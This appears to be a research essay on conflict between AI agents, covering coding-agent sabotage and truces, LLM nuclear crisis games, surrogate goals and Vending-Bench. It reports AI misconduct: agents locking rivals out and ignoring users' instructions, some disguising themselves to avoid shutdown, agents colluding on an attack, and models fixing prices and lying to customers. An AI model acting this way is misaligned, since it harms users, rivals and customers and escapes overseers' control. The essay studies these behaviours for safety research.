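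The tournament had a clear way to decide the winner, and the losers conceded. The agents began with sabotage and only later agreed to limit themselves to competing on performance. Anthropic describes the tournament as a commitment device that the agents negotiated themselves, but enforcement was its weakest part. No outside authority backed the agreement, and the obvious penalty for a loser who returned to sabotage would have been more fighting.

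The losers also learned little from the result about who would win that fight, since writing a fast Rust program does not make an agent better at locking out rivals. So the tournament worked more like a convention than like the roaring of stags. It was at least a more sensible rule than a coin toss, since users often care how well a program performs. But these users had asked for particular languages, and the losing agents stopped following those instructions.

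A truce that ended in a request for human help was less inventive, but it left the decision to someone who could change the instructions. Each run ended after four hours, so the experiment cannot show which kind of settlement lasts longer. The Go agent's original task was still unfinished, for example, and it might not have kept accepting the result in a longer run.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

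Language models behaved very differently when they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was unintended.

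Eight of the actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never gave up anything in dispute. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The models did recognise limits. All three reasoned about the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, and Claude never launched an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as restricted to military targets. But these limits allowed much more escalation than the one that held in Korea. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

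Threats rarely produced restraint either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. Retaliation sustained restraint in the 1973 animal model because a contestant could avoid it by fighting conventionally. In Payne's games, many threats were meant to make a rival retreat, and the rival often responded by escalating.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other two models, mostly because it held back while its opponents advanced, but won six of the eight games with a deadline. On a scale where 450 marks tactical nuclear use and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900. A leader that will lose for good at turn 15 has little future to protect, like an animal with no later chance to mate. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios,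 so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

Payne suggests two explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have left the models able to learn to escalate but not to surrender, or the models may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The scenarios encouraged the models to see concessions this way. In one, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. In another game, Claude explained a large escalation by saying that every rival in the world would notice if it backed down.

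A third explanation is that the models' refusal to concede may have been due as much to the rules of the game as to the models themselves. Every game produced a winner, and the models watched their share of the territory closely. A side that conceded would have fallen further behind, and because both sides chose their actions at the same time, it had no guarantee of getting anything in return.

### Advice on a single decision

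Models look more restrained when researchers ask them for one decision instead of a whole campaign. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a large set of nuclear-policy questions, including 76 crisis scenarios. In each crisis, the model advised a real country and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

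The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Repetition could account for a large part of the gap between that last rate and Payne's 95%, but probably not all of it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so players had many chances to use nuclear weapons. If two players each had an independent 2% chance of using them on every turn, at least one would do so in about 48% of such games.

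The benchmark cannot show whether a model would concede. "No escalation" means taking no military step, and a state can do that without giving up its claim. The benchmark also has no opponent to answer the model's choice, accept an apology or propose a contest.

One small check suggests that fixed options can hide a willingness to bargain. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added and asked models that chose it to explain what they would do instead. On arms control, the models could originally choose only to cooperate or not. With the new option, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Payne's models might also have offered conditional deals if the list of actions had included them.

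The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some of the five attempts but not in others. With that much variation, a single game between two copies of a model is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### Explaining the contrast

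Being copies of one model cannot by itself explain why the coding agents made peace, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also faced their own copies and mostly fought on or won by force. In Payne's simulations, two copies of Claude reached a knockout by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Those two games used different scenarios, so the difference in outcome may not come from the models.

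Copies do tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a repeated game where agents could talk and gained by cooperating, copies settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at once. Copies are probably inclined to accept a truce if one of them is inclined to offer it, but they may also all attack if one is inclined to.

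The model's generation matters more, at least in the coding experiment. Every model had the same task, number of agents and time limit, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the 4.6 models must come mainly from the models. Anthropic says the older models failed because they were repeatedly unable to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Payne's three models are also from earlier generations than Mythos 5, which fits this explanation.

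Newer models also clashed less when they shared a goal. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files, much as animals keep to territories. Only Sonnet 5 had a high completion rate while actually sharing files.

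Mythos 5's truces do not seem to come from better general behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it about level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview on broad measures of safety, and reports that it took reckless or destructive actions for its users somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In one slightly faulty set-up, many Mythos 5 agents shut down other agents that shared their resources, and some disguised themselves to avoid being shut down. The 98% figure may therefore depend on details of the coding task.

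Mythos 5 agents could be conceding because they defer to the group, which would be less reassuring than if they had weighed up the conflict. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that worked together to attack another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training models to work under the direction of other agents made them more likely to defer. Anderson thinks Mythos 5 probably had similar training, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, its agents might be easily persuaded to disregard their users' instructions as well as to stop fighting.

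Framing probably explains some of the contrast too. A coding agent can see its rivals as fellow workers. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access but worried about harming "real colleagues". In the nuclear scenarios, models played leaders whose rivals were watching for weakness.

Changing only the language a model works in can greatly affect how often it chooses to attack. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already certain to win, Sonnet 4.6 launched a needless strike in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. With the prompt kept in English, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gaps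 are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language, so a change of framing seems to work mainly on models that are already less inclined to launch.

Touchent's results also show that restraint in one setting is a poor predictor of restraint in another. With English prompts, Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but it had one of the worst records in the coding experiment. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition, although it had been the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games.

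The stakes and the options for resolving the conflict also differed. If a program ends up in the wrong language, its disappointed users can ask for another rewrite. A state that loses a war may not get another chance, so it has more reason to escalate. The coding agents could also write to one another, invent a new way to decide the dispute and appeal to a human. Payne's leaders had no higher authority to appeal to and had to choose their actions from a list.

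Being able to communicate may be especially important. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Messages do not guarantee cooperation, as the repeated game showed, but without them the coding agents would have struggled to discover that nobody was attacking them.

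Most plausibly, newer models are better at recognising conflicting instructions, and the coding task gave them an easy way to back down once they had recognised the conflict. To test this, researchers could put Mythos 5 into Payne's game and his models into the shared program. They could also add a negotiated settlement to the list of nuclear options, or tell the coding agents that backing down would be remembered as weakness.

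Developers' safety reports contain little evidence about newer models. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in them: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. A test of how well agents work together does not show how they behave when only one can succeed. The 98% truce rate therefore applies only to one model in one task, and a later model could do better or worse.

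### Agents from different developers

Every agent in the shared-program experiment faced copies of itself, so the truces they reached are very weak evidence of how rivals from different companies would behave. Copies have the same training and tend to respond to the same text in the same way, so an apology that would convince one will probably convince the others. An agent from another developer might suspect a trick or take the apology as a sign that its rival was about to give up.

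Payne's games, the main evidence here on direct conflict between models from different developers, contain several such misreadings. Once a crisis became serious, Claude often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. When GPT-5.2 did not carry out a nuclear threat, Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won the game.

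Models also differed in how often they did what they said they would. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements in 72–75% of cases, and Gemini in only 50%. A promise to stop fighting is less reliable from an agent that follows through half the time, and its rivals may not know this until it has broken a truce. Yet familiarity did not increase concessions in Payne's games, where models conceded no more to copies of themselves than to other models.

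Agents from different developers might also avoid some of the problems that copies of the same model have, because agents with different training are less likely to choose the same name, flood the same queue or attack at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, partly because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* come closer to real use in one respect, because each agent had its own owner, machine and email account. Case studies can show how such agents can fail, but not how often rivals from different companies would settle.

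A mixed group may be only as peaceful as its least willing member. In the coding experiment, a truce required all three agents to agree. If two always agree but the third agrees in only 30% of runs, at most 30% of runs can end in a truce.

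## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent, chosen so that the principal loses nothing if someone thwarts that goal. The agent has to care about it as much as the principal's real interests, so that a rival can threaten the surrogate goal instead of those interests. Unlike a truce, which needs every rival to stop fighting, a surrogate goal lets rivals bargain as hard as before and changes only what they destroy when bargaining fails.

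*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business if he stays. Bob has told his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds $100 of hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead.

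Suppose the advertisements would do $100 of damage to Bob, his agent refuses 40% of threats, and Alice carries out every threat the agent refuses.

| Average per threat | Hostile advertising | Burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
| Alice's spending | $40 | $40 |
| Damage to Bob | $40 | $0 |

Alice's prospects are the same in both columns, so she has no reason to object. Bob still loses the market 60% of the time, because a surrogate goal protects him only from threats Alice carries out. A surrogate goal also cannot prevent harm that benefits the attacker directly. When Anthropic's coding agents shut down one another's programs, they gained control of the shared machine, which they could not have gained by burning money.

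In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann imagined an agent that comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal would not interfere with anything else the agent does. In a more ambitious version, carrying out the threat would do some good. For example, Bob's agent might object to Alice giving $100 to a hospital, but only when she does it to carry out a threat. Baumann thought this version especially fragile.

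The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, cites single combat and counting coup as precedents for surrogate goals. Counting coup could let warriors compete for honour with less bloodshed by touching an enemy, but people on the Plains already cared about being touched. With a surrogate goal, the target of a threat has to start caring about something meaningless. People find this hard to do on purpose, but a developer might be able to build it into an AI agent.

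### An improvement whoever would have won

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls new instructions to delegates safe if they leave no principal worse off than the old instructions would have, regardless of how the delegates would have played under the old ones.

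In the paper's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament sends a delegate, who can bring an army or come alone, and who can demand the desert or leave it to the other country. A delegate with an army always beats one without, so by default both bring armies. The parliaments could instead tell both delegates to come alone and, if both demand the desert, to treat that as if it were a war.

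| | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies | Delegates' scores under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each | −3 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Scores are the same as the payoffs with armies, so the delegates have the same reasons to press or withdraw their demands. If both press, each delegate scores −3 but each country gets 1.

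With armies, this is a Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 8. Delegates who followed the stable mixture would make demands a quarter of the time and fight in one case in 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The parliaments can accept the new instructions without believing this estimate or agreeing on who should get the desert. If each parliament is confident that the other side will back down, each expects to get 2, and both will reject a coin toss worth 1 on average. The new instructions, however, change only what happens when both sides demand the desert, so a parliament that expects its rival to back down expects neither to gain nor to lose by accepting them.

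This argument assumes that the delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context can undermine the second assumption. A delegate who knows that no army is waiting might press a demand more boldly, even if the scores in both games have the same structure.

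Each parliament must also make its instructions depend on the other's, or one could send an army against the other's unarmed delegate. If the delegates are computer programs, each could contain the rule "come alone if the other program has this rule, and otherwise bring an army". Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can sustain any safe Pareto improvement if each side gets at least as much from the original game as it could secure against a rival trying to hurt it.

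Sometimes one side can make the change alone, as Bob does. In another of their examples, two robots choose which of two projects to work on, and the first controls a resource that both need. The second would steal from it, so the first restricts access, which slows both down. The second robot's owner can commit it to using the resource honestly while choosing between projects as it would have before. The first robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners gain at least one point in every outcome.

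The desert example works because the delegates have a harmless option they would normally ignore. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for improvements in games that have no such option. In their version of Chicken, two drivers lose 9 each if neither swerves and get 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

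Suppose the drivers agree that both will swerve on the road and that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the written choices would have earned on the road. If both wrote "dare", each must fall from 3 to −9, so they pay a total of 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this money beforehand. If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers split the price, so each is 0.33 better off than in the original game, whatever they wrote.

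This scheme replaces the crash with a debt, so the drivers must be able to pay and someone must enforce payment. The outsider profits when both drivers dare, so it must be unable to influence them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. When players could pay each other or destroy some of their own winnings, they found safe improvements in substantially more games, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because a larger payment to one player comes from the other. Rivals could therefore agree to seek a safe improvement but disagree about which one.

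### Programs that read each other

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial answer to this argument. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code before it acts. The players may be wrong about what programs the others will submit.

Suppose two people's AI assistants must agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Both assistants may still insist on the time their own person prefers, because each person is so confident that the other will yield.

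DiGiovanni and colleagues add a fallback to such programs. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash, it proposes an outcome that is better for both players. If both programs propose the same outcome, they adopt it. Otherwise, they keep to their demands. Adding a fallback cannot hurt a player unless rivals treat programs worse for having one, so a player who is sure they won't has no reason to leave it out.

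The programs might still propose different fallbacks. To avoid this, each program can list all the outcomes it would accept and adjust its list after reading the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players expect to do at least as well if they use programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. The minimum is a player's worst payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve without hurting someone else. Bargaining therefore never leaves a player worse off than giving in completely. In the meeting example, the first two times are efficient and each person's less preferred one is worth 1 to them, so both get at least 1.

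A program can offer this much without rewarding stubbornness, because a rival that holds out gets no more from the fallback than it would have got from giving in or from the clash.

In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, each player loses an average of 3 in a fight. A fallback would replace that loss with 0, the payoff for giving in. If 16% of contests still escalated, the average payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.68. But players might escalate more often once fighting became harmless. Against a Hawk, both strategies would get 0, but against a Dove, a Hawk would get 4 and a Dove only 2. Hawks would therefore take over and everyone would get 0, less than the original 1.2. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only the minimum.

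The theorem also requires players to be certain that their rivals will not respond to a more generous fallback by offering worse terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, has since found that the current version offers the fallback even to a rival that negotiates more aggressively, so such a rival has little to lose. The center thinks a conditional offer would fix this weakness but has not yet confirmed it formally.

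The model also assumes that the programs read each other's code exactly, that every player knows all the payoffs, and that all players commit at the same time. Agents built on language models fit the first assumption poorly, because nobody can reliably predict such a model's decisions by reading its internal numbers.

### Teaching language models to accept the substitute

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat against a surrogate goal as they would to a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. The researchers asked for 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

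They compared four methods:

- Prompting explains surrogate goals to the model and instructs it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which the answer to a surrogate threat matches the usual answer to the real one.
- Detect–translate–respond divides the task among three separate conversations. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and then answers the rewritten version.
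- The fourth method follows the same three steps but uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Separate conversations prevent the model that answers from knowing that the threat is harmless, which might make it less willing to give in.

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior most closely. The three-step method was almost as accurate, with or without the fine-tuned translator, and prompting was much less accurate. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning's narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The three-step method's advantage over prompting is more convincing because it held across the models tested.

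An agent with a surrogate goal should not prevent people from burning money when nobody has made a threat. The researchers checked this with 1,216 other scenarios, including some in which a fire endangers a house with money inside. The table shows roughly how far each method shifted the models' decisions.

| Method | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Detect–translate–respond | at most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
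| Prompting, with written reasoning | just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the prompt | about 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | more than 10 |

The three-step method has small side effects because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question. Both this method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general ability. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

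All the models were from the era of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, several generations ago. Newer models may follow plain instructions more accurately, so the gap between prompting and the other methods could have narrowed. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports from its own experience that current models still reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. But an agent doesn't need to be able to reason about the theory to respond to threats correctly.

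The researchers' prompts partly shaped the models' usual behavior. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers wrote longer prompts to correct both habits. The study shows that a model can carry over a given pattern of responses from one kind of threat to another, but not that the pattern is wise. It also had no live threatener, so it cannot show whether rivals would change their target.

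### Whether threateners would switch

Alice chooses her target according to what she thinks Bob's agent values. If she believes the surrogate goal is a bluff, she will still threaten to advertise. Baumann points out that Bob is then no worse off than without a surrogate goal, as long as his agent still responds to real threats in its usual way.

An agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, because publicity invites threats against that goal. Baumann suggests either announcing the goal before adopting it or building it into an AI system from the start. A rival might also verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of the agent. The three-step method could make verification easier, since a short program is easier to check than a trained model, but the rival would still need proof that the agent runs that program. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld,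 2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. Such commitments would suit rivals that expect to meet again and have reputations to lose.

Alice may also prefer the real target for reasons that Bob cannot see. Advertisements might bring her customers, or they might damage her reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this kind of uncertainty. For illustration, suppose the cost of the advertisements to Alice is equally likely to be anything from $70 to $130, and only she knows it. Bob can make the surrogate more attractive by having his agent consider a smaller fire just as bad as the advertisements. The last column assumes that his agent still gives in to 60% of threats.

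| Amount Alice must threaten to burn | Chance that she prefers burning to advertising | Smallest gain that makes the threat worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $67 |
| $85 | 75% | $57 |
| $70 | 100% | $47 |

A surrogate that is easier for Alice to threaten draws more threats away from Bob's business, but it also makes threats worthwhile for smaller gains, so Bob will face more of them. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this trade-off. If Bob knew exactly how hard each threat was for Alice, making the surrogate slightly easier to threaten would be enough to divert her threats.

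Bob could instead make his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but note that if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal through incompetence, Bob's agent will not respond to her real threat as Bob would have wanted.

Alice might also threaten to do both things at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate with no upper limit, so that someone who wants more pressure can threaten to burn more money or build a bigger sphere.

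A surrogate goal can encourage threats even at the same price. For example, Bob might sue Alice over false advertisements, but he cannot sue her for burning her own money. A surrogate that is much harder to threaten is also risky, because threateners might harm Bob's real interests to discourage him from adopting it. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that is as easy to threaten as the real goal. Because this balance can shift, for example if better mining makes platinum cheap, he suggests a rule that selects a new surrogate as circumstances change.

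Bob may also be tempted to change his own behavior. Once refusal is harmless, he could tell his agent to refuse every threat, but then Alice would have no reason to threaten the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement. A stricter version would also require these demands to match what the agent would have demanded if it had known from the beginning that its rival would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% of a prize passes the weaker test, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge. Bob could reduce the temptation by adopting the surrogate goal before deciding anything else about how to bargain, because the agent that makes those decisions would then have something to lose if the threat goes ahead.

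Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios allow only two responses to a threat, giving in or refusing. A real business owner could also answer hostile advertisements with favorable ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Advertisements might also draw in a third company that burning money wouldn't affect. Translating each response might be impossible in such cases, so the researchers suggest instead comparing how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

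Threats that affect several parties cause a related problem. If Alice's advertisements would hurt every restaurant on Bob's street, she can pressure all the owners at once. If each owner's agent has a different surrogate goal, a threat to burn money might influence only Bob's agent, so Alice may go back to threatening to advertise. The owners could avoid this by choosing surrogates that overlap in the same way as their real interests. Baumann considers this a hard coordination problem, partly because an owner might do better by choosing an unusual surrogate that few people bother to threaten.

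## Building restraint into agents and the systems they share

A surrogate goal does not stop rivals from fighting. To limit the fighting itself, developers could train agents to hold back, or the operators of a shared server or market could make the most damaging moves impossible or unprofitable. When Anthropic's coding agents fought over a program, they had administrator rights on the machine that held it. Accounts without those rights would have stopped an agent from locking out its rivals, and different training might have done so too.

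### Habits a developer could train

A restrained agent would never use certain means, and it would respond proportionately to breaches. It would also concede after a fair loss and call a human when its instructions conflict with another agent's.

Written principles are a good way to ban certain methods of competing. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants them to have and includes some hard constraints. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests of whether the model refuses to violate these constraints however someone frames the request. A developer could add a rule to such a document against disabling another agent's account or deleting its work.

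Restraint needs exceptions, and these are hard to define. Agents that guard a network, for example, have to shut down malicious programs. But in the coding experiment, agents quickly decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, so an exception for hostile programs would have permitted nearly everything they did.

Proportionate retaliation is easier to learn through practice. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents play one another many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned the most reward. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned this way to keep prices above the competitive level. If one algorithm undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war, though nobody had taught them to. The retaliation was limited and effective, but customers paid higher prices as a result.

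An agent that trains only with peaceful partners has no chance to learn retaliation, and one that trains only with attackers may learn to strike first. A useful mixture would include partners that break a rule by accident, so that the agent also learns to stop retaliating.

Concession is harder to train because under ordinary rewards it earns the same as failure. Suppose an agent earns 1 only for finishing its task. If it has lost a fair contest but would still have a 20% chance of finishing by going back to sabotage, then sabotage is worth 0.2. The developer therefore has to reward concession by more than 0.2 or penalise sabotage. But too large a reward would weaken the agent's effort to win. With an even chance of winning, the agent gains 0.35 by competing rather than conceding at the start if the reward for conceding is 0.3, but only 0.05 if it is 0.9.

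Fine-tuning could also teach agents to concede, much as it has taught models to treat surrogate threats like real ones. The training examples would need to include unfair contests that the agent should not accept, or the agent might concede to any rival that claimed victory.

Developers already test whether a model reports a problem to a human when it cannot complete a task as instructed. Anthropic, for example, asks a model to label a bug report that does not exist. The model should report the problem and wait, but an overeager one invents a bug report and labels it. Opus 4.8 behaved this way less often than any earlier Claude model, and suitable prompts reduced the rate further. A similar test for conflicts could give two agents incompatible instructions and count how often they ask for help before damaging each other's work. However, an agent that stops at every disagreement is of little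 use to someone who wants it to work unsupervised. Anthropic regards the balance between asking for help and working independently as an open problem.

### Learning to enforce rules, even pointless ones

An agent may follow a rule only while others enforce it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines how agents learn to follow and enforce rules. The agents gathered berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The harm came after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry.

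In some runs, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating it gave an agent a visible mark. Agents earned a reward for punishing a marked agent and lost points for punishing an unmarked one. The taboo helped them learn to avoid the poison, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. The agents broke this rule often enough to give one another more practice at noticing and punishing violations. They learned to punish before they learned to comply, and began complying once others were punishing reliably.

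Developers might therefore prepare agents to enforce important rules by having them practise on trivial ones. But the researchers chose both taboos and rewarded the agents that enforced them. In a real dispute, an agent that retaliates usually loses something by doing so, so each agent may leave retaliation to others.

Practice at enforcement could also entrench bad rules. Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior in a group, whatever its other consequences. Rachum and colleagues' experienced agents preserved an arbitrary ranking in this way.

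In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) then let agents develop the rules themselves. Every agent could see whom the others punished and for what. Each learned to predict what the group would punish, and received an internal reward for punishing the same behavior. The agents came to share rules, which under some conditions helped them cooperate.

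Language models can become more cooperative without retraining. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. Each point in the pot returned only 0.4 points to the agent that gave it, but if everyone gave everything, each agent ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

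The researchers privately asked each agent what the others usually gave and what they ought to give, and included the answers in its later prompts. This raised contributions with all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points. Letting agents form groups by reputation gave low contributors fewer opportunities but hardly changed how much they gave. After the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' expectations recovered faster than their contributions did, so a group may agree again on how to behave before its behavior recovers.

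These experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini and ran each condition ten times. The method is easy enough to try on newer models, since the operator of a shared system could require each agent to state the relevant rule before acting, regardless of who trained it.

### Vending-Bench Arena

The best evidence that training can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it comes from Vending-Bench, a business simulation from the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email, setting prices and dealing with customers. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to, trade with and pay one another. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on one system card, reports that the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents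 with shutdown. That threat gives an agent a reason to harm its rivals and little future to protect if it falls behind.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed prices, deceived rivals and exploited a desperate one. It had lied to suppliers that it bought only from them, and to customers about refunds. After promising one customer $3.50, it considered ignoring her emails because "every dollar counts". The prompt instructed the model to do what it took to maximise profits and specified that only the bank balance would count. Anthropic was unsure how much this wording mattered, but warned developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

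Opus 4.7 behaved similarly. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training inadvertently contributed to misbehavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the concerning conduct seen in earlier models.

Anderson says that the earlier lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that the lying about refunds and suppliers did disappear, but that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

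Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways too, so this was not a controlled experiment. The explanation also does not cover Opus 4.6, which had misbehaved before Opus 4.7 existed, and Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.6 had received similar training. Still, Anthropic can inspect its own training and tracks how parts of it affect behavior, so its account is better than an outsider's guess.

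Removing the training also made Opus 4.8 a worse trader. The table shows the final balances when each model ran a business alone, at two reasoning settings.

| | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| **Opus 4.8** | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Its training was probably only part of the reason. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more often and may have lost information. But the gap was still large at high effort. Anthropic seems to have removed some of the model's defences along with its aggression, which made it more like the Mice in the 1973 simulation than the Retaliators.

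Honesty does not have to be this expensive. In the Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and still earned more than Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. But GPT-5.5 also took part in price cartels, so its honesty with customers about refunds did not mean it was restrained in every way.

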